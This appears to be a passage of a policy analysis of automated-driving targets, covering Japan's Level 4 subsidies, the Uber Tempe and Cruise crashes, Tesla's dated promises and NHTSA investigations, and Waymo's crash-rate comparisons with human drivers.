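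A target that counts places may have made some of this worse. Under such a target, a golf cart on a quiet lane counts as much as a taxi service across a city, which encourages a government to spread its money thinly. In November 2024 Japan had 17 year-round services on ordinary roads at various levels of automation, according to government slides published by FORUM8. Six of them used small carts that travelled at no more than 12 km/h. The Digital Agency now worries that small trials produce too little driving data to train the newest systems.

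### A target of 10,000 vehicles

In January 2026 the cabinet adopted the target of 10,000 vehicles by fiscal 2030. The target is less clear than some summaries, which call these Level 4 vehicles. At a meeting in May, a member of the government's expert group asked whether it covered only Level 4 or also "L2++", a Japanese label for advanced driver assistance in which the driver must still watch the road. The Digital Agency's minutes, *Mobility Working Group (16th)* (2026), record no direct answer. A transport ministry official said that the figure was a broad and very ambitious goal rather than a sum of expected projects, and that it was about a thousand times the number of permits so far.

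Such a number may motivate ministries and carmakers, but it is a poor way to check progress. If officials eventually count L2++ buses and taxis, they could announce success with thousands of vehicles that all need an attentive driver. They could avoid this by publishing a separate figure for each level now, before anyone knows which will be easier to reach.

The government had also aimed for private cars to drive at Level 4 on motorways by about 2025. According to MLIT (2026), carmakers now plan to sell cars with AI-based driving from 2027, initially at Level 2. The same slides list fiscal 2027 for Nissan's driverless taxis, Toyota's driverless shuttle, and Isuzu's buses and trucks. The government wants commercial services in its 13 areas by the same year. Whether the companies chose their dates independently or planned around the government's, the agreement is weak evidence that the technology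 will be ready that year.

### Grants tied to the date

Japan's dates have their clearest effect on subsidies. In fiscal 2024 a local project could qualify for a grant if it was likely to reach Level 4 eventually. The fiscal 2025 terms, summarised in slides published by the communications ministry, MIC, offered up to ¥300 million for pioneering projects that other areas could copy, such as large buses and taxis. Other projects could get up to ¥100 million if they were expected to reach Level 4 early. Under the draft terms for fiscal 2026, set out in MLIT's *令和８年度自動運転社会実装推進事業概要（案）* (2025), each local authority had to publish a plan for reaching Level 4 along its entire route by fiscal 2027 at the latest, and would have to repay part of the grant if it missed the target. The grant covers four-fifths of costs, up to ¥400 million.

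This could create schedule pressure. A small town that is behind schedule in early 2028 would have a financial reason to press for a permit, or to choose the easiest road instead of the one where residents need a bus. One member of the expert group objected that such conditions treat research like the purchase of finished equipment and had made some local governments reluctant. Another feared that targets for vehicle numbers would exhaust start-ups that still needed to develop their technology.

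The conditions also have some merit. Years of short trials had produced few lasting services, and a ministry that keeps paying for trials without asking for results is wasting public money. Requiring the service to cover the entire route also means that a bus like Osaka's could not qualify by covering only 2.5 kilometres. Better conditions might let a town keep the grant if it publishes evidence that its vehicle is not yet safe enough, and demand repayment only if it has not done the work.

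The applicant cannot issue its own permit, which limits the danger. However, MLIT helps write the vehicle safety standards, pays the grants and is responsible for the 10,000 target. Its safety staff may be independent in practice, but these roles give the ministry reasons both to approve vehicles and to hold them back.

### Screening, and two services that waited

In 2024 the government pledged to shorten its screening of Level 4 services to two months. Here a date appears to affect a gate, but whether it weakens the gate depends on how officials save the time. The standard stays the same if they answer questions earlier and stop asking for the same documents twice, but it falls if they drop tests or approve incomplete applications to meet the deadline.

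Most of the measures the ministries have described are harmless. They publish a handbook on the procedures and update it with examples from past reviews. In October 2025 the police opened a channel for developers' questions about traffic law, and developers had sent about 80 cases by the following May, according to the Cabinet Office's *地域活性化・人手不足対応ワーキング・グループ（第10回） 議事録* (2026). One developer asked whether a vehicle could cross a striped road marking to reach a right-turn lane when the queue was long. The police replied that the law did not forbid it. An answer like that saves weeks of uncertainty without making any vehicle less safe. It would still be worth comparing the applications officials approved before and after the change to see whether they asked for less evidence afterward.

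On the Kesennuma bus line in north-eastern Japan, by contrast, the operator delayed the launch after its Level 4 system won approval in March 2024, at a time when the country badly needed more services to reach its target. The target date carried no penalty and seems to have put little pressure on the operator. The Digital Agency's list of permits to May 2026 includes one for Tome and Minamisanriku, two municipalities on the line, so the project probably completed the remaining legal step later.

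A second example is a small accident in October 2023, when a Level 4 cart in Eiheiji, Fukui, hit the pedal of a parked bicycle because its camera had failed to recognise the bicycle. Nobody on board was hurt, but the service stopped until the following March while engineers improved the vehicles' object recognition, Arab News Japan reported. Eiheiji had the country's only Level 4 service at the time, so the suspension left Japan with none. The country was supposed to have 50 about two years later.

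Both cases predate the repayment rule, however, and involve only two operators. They show that people can resist a national target, but a town that faces having to repay part of its grant may find it harder to do so.

### A change of technology that the levels missed

Most of Japan's early services used rule-based driving, in which engineers wrote instructions for each situation and the vehicle relied on a detailed three-dimensional map of its route. End-to-end driving uses a single AI model for everything from recognising the surroundings to choosing a path. It needs no such map, so extending it to new roads costs less. The Digital Agency now thinks end-to-end driving could become the core technology for self-driving.

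A Digital Agency official told the expert group in May 2026 that many companies had not expected end-to-end driving to spread so quickly. Turing, a Japanese start-up that had worked on end-to-end driving since 2021, told a Cabinet Office group that the approach had not been widely accepted until about mid-2025. It also showed a video of its car driving through Tokyo's crowded Ginza district with no human intervention.

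SAE levels do not reflect this kind of capability jump, because a rule-based bus and an end-to-end bus can both be Level 4. The difference still matters for safety reviews, because an investigator can read the instructions in a rule-based system but will find it hard to establish afterwards why an end-to-end model made a particular choice. The government therefore plans to develop new safety assessment methods for end-to-end vehicles. Because it revises the roadmap every year, it could add the new technology to the 2026 edition without waiting for a target to expire. However, one industry representative complained that the discussion had suddenly returned to basic technology after moving from trials to implementation.

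### China's sales shares

China's car industry expressed its expectations as shares of sales, whereas Japan counted places. In a 2020 roadmap, the China Society of Automotive Engineers expected Level 2 and Level 3 vehicles together to make up more than half of new sales in 2025. It expected their share to reach 70% by 2030, with Level 4 vehicles making up a further 20%.

The 2025 forecast nominally came true, since more than half of the new passenger cars sold in China that year had Level 2 features. But the Chinese government gave its first conditional approvals to Level 3 models only in December 2025, so almost all of those cars needed a driver to watch the road. Because the roadmap combined Level 2 and Level 3 in one figure, the forecast could come true with hardly any progress from driver assistance to automated driving. The 20% share for Level 4 in 2030 will be much harder to reach,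 and driverless taxis in a number of cities will not come close to it.

### What the dates brought forward

Supporters of dated roadmaps can fairly reply that a missed target may still have been worth setting. Japan's law was ready when the vehicles were. The first Level 3 car reached the market within a year of the legal change that allowed it, and Eiheiji's Level 4 service began a month after the permit system took effect. If the government had waited for finished vehicles before starting on the law, those launches would probably have come later.

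The targets also helped to direct money. In fiscal 2024 the government funded 99 projects, at least one in every prefecture. Their problems with parked cars and weak mobile signals are now on record for the 13 selected areas to work on. It is hard to know how much of this the dates caused. Japan has a severe shortage of bus drivers and a huge car industry to protect, and either would have given the government a reason to act. But ministries, phone companies and bus operators had to prepare together, which is easier with a shared target year.

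Preparation was uneven, though. In mid-2026 the Japanese government was still working out how its transport safety board would investigate crashes involving self-driving vehicles. If Japan had met its target, about 50 driverless services would have been carrying passengers by March of that year without a dedicated system for investigating their crashes.

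## Uber and Cruise: did schedules contribute to the failures?

The Japanese operators that held back their vehicles had no penalty to fear for missing a date. Uber and Cruise, two American companies whose self-driving cars seriously hurt pedestrians, had launch plans, strong competitors and very expensive programmes to justify. For schedule pressure to have caused the harm in either case, four things must be true:

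1. A date existed.
2. The people making safety decisions knew about it.
3. They dropped a safeguard or overrode a warning because of it.
4. That decision contributed to the harm.

The tables below mark a step as documented if investigators, company documents or executives' public statements support it. A step is inferred if the evidence fits but nobody recorded the connection, and missing if there is no evidence for it.

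### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 with a driving system built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. Uber intended the system for Level 4 automation, but the car still had an operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed.

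The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
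| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
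| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system detects an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; the system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it treated her as a series of new objects, several of them apparently stationary. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so the NTSB concluded that the company should have anticipated the risk.

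Engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g or starting to brake very abruptly. If braking within those limits could still prevent the crash after the delay, the system would brake. Otherwise it would only sound an alert and slow down gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

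The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said the two radar systems used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. In the simulations, its braking avoided the collision in 17 cases and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got a similar result on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

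The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely reviewed the footage. When managers did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phone use.

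Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second operator, who sat in the passenger seat and logged unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made logging easier, and it assigned that job to the driver as well. According to the NTSB, this removed a safeguard and increased the demands on the remaining operator, who now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, overseeing operators weakly and lacking measures against complacency, and traced all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

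None of the Board's 19 findings mentions a launch date or schedule pressure. The closest reference in the report is Uber's explanation that using one operator "allowed the company to increase the number of test vehicles". The Board examined Uber's safety procedures in detail but did not reconstruct managers' motives, so the omission is only weak evidence that the schedule played no part.

### Uber's dates

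It is unclear exactly what Uber had to achieve by December 2018, because press reports describe different goals: approval for a test, a launch, and a service without drivers. ABC15's *Uber's vision for self-driving cars unclear after pedestrian death in Arizona* carried a New York Times report that, according to internal documents, by early 2018 Uber wanted Arizona's regulators to let it begin trials of a driverless taxi service by that December. An earlier account in Fortune (2018), also based on the Times, said Uber was to launch a service by December. Jalopnik's *Uber Wanted To Put You In A Driverless Car* reported that Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told the New Yorker the company had believed it could offer a driverless service by the end of 2018.

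Uber's year-end goal was ambitious. In March 2018 its cars in Arizona were struggling to meet a target of 20 km between operator interventions, according to Times reporting in Autofile. Waymo reported about 9,000 km (nearly 5,600 miles) between interventions in California the previous year. The companies may have counted interventions differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The same report described "mounting pressure" to meet the year-end goal and to give Khosrowshahi a glitch-free ride when he visited in April.

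In 2018, Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees and saw internal documents. Staff called the planned trip "Dara's ride", and sources said the unit's leaders feared that Khosrowshahi would close it. In November 2017, a product document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a large year-end demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. Some employees also received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, though Uber said that only a few people received them and that it had ended the practice.

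| Step | Evidence at Uber | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A date existed | End of 2018 for a service in Arizona; about April 2018 for the chief executive's ride | Documented |
| Staff knew about it | Internal planning documents and employees' accounts | Documented |
| Someone dropped a safeguard or overrode a warning because of it | Removal of the second operator during a push for more test miles; emergency braking turned off two days after the product document | Inferred |
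| The decision contributed to harm | NTSB findings that one operator and suppressed braking increased the risk | Documented as added risk, though nobody can know whether a second operator would have saved Herzberg |

The strongest evidence that the schedule mattered is that Uber removed the second operator. Around October 2017, Uber merged two groups to offer a driverless service "as quickly as possible", according to the Times text in Dailymotion's *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*. It also mostly stopped carrying passengers so that operators could focus on accumulating miles. Using one operator per car let it drive more miles without hiring twice as many people. This suggests that Uber gave up a safeguard to develop the technology faster. But there is no record of a manager choosing one operator to meet the 2018 date, and a company without a date might also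 have wanted cheaper miles.

Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, gave a different explanation in a statement attached to the report. He wrote that Uber decided it no longer needed the observer because testing was going well and logging had become easier. In his view the company, like its operator, had become complacent about a system that usually worked.

The case that the schedule led Uber to restrict braking is weaker. In their email, the engineers gave safety as the reason, since a sudden stop or swerve can endanger other drivers. Uber's cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many followed an unnecessary stop, but the engineers had some reason to worry about abrupt braking. One employee told Business Insider that gentler responses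 might also produce a smoother ride, so both safety and comfort could have been motives.

There is no evidence that the schedule affected the decision to switch off Volvo's braking. Uber and Volvo solved the radar and brake conflicts before testing resumed in December 2018, so a solution was possible within nine months of the crash. It would help to know whether anyone proposed this work before the crash and was told there was no time.

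Uber also received warnings. Robbie Miller, a manager, told executives that several backup drivers "appear to not have been properly vetted or trained", according to Fortune (2018). Sherman (2018) reported in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* that his email also warned of frequent accidents. But Miller raised his concerns only five days before the crash. A large company can easily fail to act on an email in five days even without a launch to prepare for, so the email is poor evidence that executives overrode him to protect a launch date.

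### The Cruise collision

General Motors (GM), Cruise's majority owner, announced in 2017 that it would launch a self-driving taxi service in large cities in 2019. In July 2019, Cruise postponed the launch, saying that it needed more testing. GM told investors in 2021 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in 2022.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then drove on with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise maintained that its car could not have avoided hitting her, but the dragging was a separate failure. According to Davina News' *GM Cruise probe finds poor leadership at center of accident response*, the engineering firm Exponent found that the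 software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

Level 4 requires a car to perform its fallback without human help, and this car did so by pulling over. Pulling over is normally sensible, but here it made the woman's injuries worse. Meeting the Level 4 requirement did not ensure that the car would choose the right fallback.

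The next day, Cruise staff met regulators and showed them video of the crash but did not point out that the car had dragged the woman. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise insisted it had shown the full video. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. California's Public Utilities Commission also suspended Cruise's permit, and the company soon stopped operating driverless cars nationwide.

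Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's response to the accident. The firm's lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). In their January 2024 report, the lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. They called it "a fundamentally flawed approach" to assume that a video relieved Cruise of its duty to explain what had happened.

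SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024) reported that the lawyers found no intentional deception. That finding looks generous given Cruise's November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, in which the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

| Step | Evidence at Cruise | Status |
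|---|---|---|
| A date existed | 2019 launch; revenue goal for 2030 | Documented |
| Staff knew about it | GM announced both publicly, but there is no direct evidence about the people who designed the car's response to collisions | Inferred |
| Someone dropped a safeguard or overrode a warning because of it | No known example | Missing |
| The decision contributed to harm | The dragging worsened the injuries, but nothing connects it to a date or target | Missing |

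The 2019 launch date is unlikely to have caused a crash four years later, especially since Cruise had postponed the launch to do more testing. The growth goals could have contributed, because with more cars on the road, a rare software error is likely to hurt someone sooner even if nobody has dropped a safeguard. In that case, the appropriate remedy would be to limit fleet size until the safety evidence improves. Moving the revenue target would help only if it slowed the expansion.

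Growth goals may also have given staff a reason to protect Cruise's permits by saying as little as possible, though this is speculation. Their silence came after the woman was injured, so it could not have caused her injuries, but it left other people exposed to the same fault because Cruise's driverless cars stayed on the road for about three more weeks.

Quinn Emanuel's assignment was to examine how Cruise dealt with regulators and the media after the crash, not how Cruise had decided to expand, so the investigation was not designed to settle whether commercial pressure played a part. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients included both GM and Cruise. He notes that the report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions and almost nothing about GM's dealings with Cruise, where evidence of pressure from the owner would most likely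 appear.

GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash had also damaged chief executive Mary Barra's plan to turn GM into "a transportation company of the future", as Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) put it. An owner with that much at stake can push for results without setting a target year.

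### Would the pressure have existed without dates?

Weak safety culture explains some of Uber's failures better than schedule pressure does. At the time of the crash, the Advanced Technologies Group had a technical system safety team but no operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. It had a drug-testing policy but never tested the operator, even after the crash. Skipping a drug test saves almost no time, so a launch date doesn't convincingly explain that failure. The two causes can still reinforce each other, because managers who reward speed give staff less reason to raise safety problems.

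Money and competition also put strong pressure on Uber's self-driving unit. It was losing $100 million to $200 million a quarter, and Khosrowshahi had considered closing it until a summit in Pittsburgh, only days before Herzberg's death, persuaded him and other executives to continue. The unit's leaders had therefore spent the previous months with its survival in doubt, and they would have wanted to impress Khosrowshahi whether or not they had a launch date. But the planned ride and demonstration turned that wish into a requirement for engineers, with a limit on bad experiences.

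Comparing the companies provides the best evidence against blaming dates alone. Cruise had announced a 2019 launch and faced the same competitors, yet it put two safety drivers in its test cars when Uber used one, according to Fortune (2019). Uber itself later combined a date with stronger safeguards. In September 2018, its self-driving leaders heard that they needed to "demonstrate something very publicly by 2019". But when testing resumed that December, the cars had two operators and working Volvo brakes, and they drove no faster than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. A fatal crash and intense scrutiny had changed Uber's priorities, so its case can't isolate the effect of a date, but it does show that a company can have one and still keep its safeguards.

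Uber's plan included a gate. Eric Meyhofer, who led the self-driving unit, had said that cars would operate without safety drivers only if Uber could prove them safe. Herzberg died at an earlier stage, when Uber was relying on the operator to make an immature system safe enough to test. Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission or explain how it would keep operators attentive. Pennsylvania's guidance, published after the crash, asks developers testing above 25 mph to use a second operator or give a single operator enhanced training. Uber had been testing at up to 45 mph in Tempe, so a similar rule in Arizona would have covered its decision to remove the second operator.

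Cruise had qualified under California's existing permit system. The DMV could withdraw a permit when the evidence changed, but it relied partly on Cruise to report what its cars had done.

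## Tesla, Waymo and Level 3: crash risk across the driving levels

Uber's operator in Tempe was watching television instead of the road. Google had seen its own employees grow similarly inattentive more than five years earlier, and it gave up on cars that need a supervising driver. Tesla sold such cars to millions of people. The two companies' records, along with the short history of Level 3, are the best available evidence on whether crash risk rises with the level number.

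### Google's commuters

Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes a trial in the autumn of 2012, when Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to staff volunteers for the freeway part of their commute. The volunteers merged onto the freeway themselves, settled into a lane and switched the software on. They had promised in writing to pay attention at all times, and they knew a camera was filming them. They found their commutes less tiring, but they stopped watching the road. One turned round at 65 mph (105 km/h) to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone.

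Some test users of Google's autopilot feature napped or put on makeup, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017). John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said the company had changed course in 2013. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* quotes him as saying that the better a driver-assistance system becomes, "the more likely humans would be to trust it too much".

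Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but research on how long people take to resume driving discouraged it. A Virginia Tech study found that drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. In a US government study, some took up to 17 seconds, long enough for a car at freeway speed to travel more than a quarter of a mile. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2017) reported a later Stanford experiment in which most drivers playing a smartphone game needed more than five seconds.

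The trial is weak evidence. Google did not publish how many volunteers took part or how often they looked away, and people in ordinary cars also reach for their phones. Google also had another reason to remove the driver, because it wanted to carry people who cannot drive. Still, it gave up a freeway system that CarAdvice's *Napping driver leads Google to end level-three Autonomous development* describes as its intended "quick route to market". The article calls the system Level 3, which may have been the eventual aim, but the volunteers had to watch the road constantly, as a Level 2 driver must.

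### Does better automation make worse supervisors?

Laboratory studies support Google's worry. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) pooled 18 experiments on people working with different degrees of automation. As the automation did more of the job, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people recovered less well when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began selecting actions. A Level 2 car is past that point because it decides when to steer and brake.

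In the harm-rate product, better routine performance lowers the chance of failure, but poorer recovery raises the chance that nobody catches it. Suppose new software cuts a car's dangerous errors from 100 to 20 per million kilometres, but drivers relax and miss 10% of them instead of 2%. Two errors per million kilometres get past the driver both before and after the change, so the drive is more comfortable but no safer.

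Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) questioned whether the finding applies outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they did not find the predicted trade-off among licensed operators working in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the prediction about failures.

The laboratory results are probably the better guide for cars. Nuclear operators train for years, follow written procedures, work beside colleagues and often have minutes to respond, whereas a driver may be alone, with a few seconds to act and no training in supervising software. Jamieson and Skraaning's result suggests that training and teamwork could prevent some of the decline in supervision, but a carmaker selling to the public can't rely on either.

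### Tesla's dates

Tesla introduced Autopilot, its Level 2 system, in 2015. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, has been attaching dates to full self-driving ever since.

| Made | Promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed |
| October 2024 | Production of the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel | Before 2027 | Met; in service from September 2026 |
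| January 2025 | Paid driverless rides in Austin, Texas | June 2025 | Partly met; rides began with an employee in the passenger seat |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed |

Tesla's early dates embarrassed the company and, unlike a wrong forecast from an analyst, also cost its customers money. From 2016 Tesla sold an option called Full Self-Driving, so customers were paying in advance for something that Musk kept describing as a year or so away.

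The Austin launch shows how a company can meet a date by delivering less than it promised. Tesla opened the service on 22 June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car and began removing the monitors only in January 2026. This was much better for other road users than launching without monitors, as promised, but it made the launch weak evidence that the cars could drive unsupervised. Tesla could describe the service as Level 4 with or without the monitors, because SAE assigns levels by design intent.

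### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, investigated Autopilot from August 2021 to April 2024. It examined 956 crashes and looked for trends in 467 of them, according to the motoring site InsideEVs. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reports 49 serious injuries in addition to the deaths. In 78 incidents the driver had at least five seconds to react to the hazard but did not brake or steer around it.

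NHTSA concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" did not suit a feature that drivers could use so freely. In older Teslas, a driver could pass the hands-on-wheel check by wedging an orange into the steering wheel. Drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could do, which led to misuse that Tesla could have foreseen. The agency found that such misuse had apparently contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes.

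In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot. According to NHTSA's summary of the recall filing, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient in certain circumstances for a feature that needs constant human supervision. Autopilot had met J3016's definition of Level 2 throughout, because the standard does not require driver monitoring or limits on where a feature works at that level. The investigation therefore supports Koopman's view that meeting the definition does not make a car safe.

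The agency's crash count does not establish that driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it, because a count is not a rate. Its files contain only the occasions when supervision failed, since a driver who looked up in time and braked left no crash to investigate. The 78 cases therefore show how supervision breaks down, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it does.

### Full Self-Driving under investigation

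Full Self-Driving, which Tesla now labels "Supervised", follows a route through city streets and motorways. It is still Level 2 because the driver must watch the road. By March 2026 it was under three federal investigations, according to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site.

| Subject | Opened | Vehicles covered | Incidents identified by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to poor visibility | October 2024 | 2.4 million, later 3.2 million | Nine, including one death; six more under review |
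| Traffic violations, such as running red lights | October 2025 | About 2.9 million | 58 |
| Tesla's reporting of crashes | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The first investigation is the furthest along. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which it must do before seeking a recall, according to Chakraborty's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (2026). The second, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), concerns whether the software recognises signals, signs and lane markings.

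More deaths have followed. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in which a Tesla crossed a median into the path of an oncoming car and a man died. Tesla reported that its driver assistance was engaged but had details of the crash redacted. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three further cases in federal filings. The redactions make it hard for outsiders to learn which software was running, let alone whether the driver had time to intervene.

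Some crashes may be missing from Tesla's data. Senator Markey's office argues in a letter that the company sometimes receives no data from a crashed car, reportedly including cars in several fatal crashes. If the worst crashes are the most likely to destroy the equipment that reports them, Tesla's figures will make its cars look safer than they are.

### Tesla's robotaxis in late 2026

Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. They have no pedals, steering wheel or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had concluded that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the agency checks their reasoning after the launch. One question is how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain standards do not apply to a car without controls.

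In October NHTSA began considering a petition about speeding in school zones. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026) estimates that about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis are affected and lists four incidents, none of them a crash.

Tesla's small fleet of Cybercabs was in eight crashes in its first two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that the cars were travelling at no more than about 8 km/h in the four crashes during driverless service. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board. The Level 4 service thus had the milder crashes, but nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate without knowing how far the cars drove.

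Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter highly critical of Tesla, cites five interventions by remote operators as a reason to doubt that the robotaxis are Level 4. Under the SAE committee chair's test, their level depends on whether the operators sent the cars instructions or steered them.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

The latest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo with human drivers comes from the company's own researchers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analyzed 56.7 million miles that Waymo vehicles drove without a human driver through January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from federally required reports and its mileage from the company. They calculated the human benchmark from police crash reports and state estimates of miles driven, matched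 to Waymo's by place, vehicle type and road type.

The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer such crashes with a reported injury than human drivers (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag deployed (76% to 98%). They also had statistically significant reductions in injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and in single-vehicle and secondary crashes. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types.

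Waymo has since extended the comparison on its website. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. The table gives crashes with any reported injury per million miles, whoever was at fault.

| Area | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
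| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's rate varies by less than a factor of two between cities, while the human benchmark varies by more than a factor of three, so most of the difference between a 65% and a 90% reduction comes from the benchmark. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which is reasonable because dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the overall reduction would be about 74%, which is still a large one.

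The figure for the worst crashes is less certain because there were so few of them. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about three compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. A standard calculation for three observed crashes gives a plausible range of about one to nine, or a reduction of 85% to 99%.

Independent researchers have found a similar but smaller effect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reports its study in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

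The institute found that Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was 35% lower than the human rate, compared with the 90% reduction in the table. The two figures cover different crashes: one includes those that only dent a bumper, and the other includes only those that cause injuries. In Austin, the institute found Waymo's rate 4% higher than the human rate, though the sample was small. A single percentage for Waymo's safety is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which crashes and places it covers.

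*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a paper from October 2026, checks the results another way, without mileage data. It compares the mix of crash types across all driverless operators with the mix for human drivers. This comparison cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often, but its results for intersections and single-vehicle crashes are in the same direction as Waymo's.

The comparison is also with average human driving, a lower standard than the careful and competent driver in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. Waymo would find it hard to show from crash rates alone that it meets the British standard, because nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

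### Freeways, where the published comparison stops

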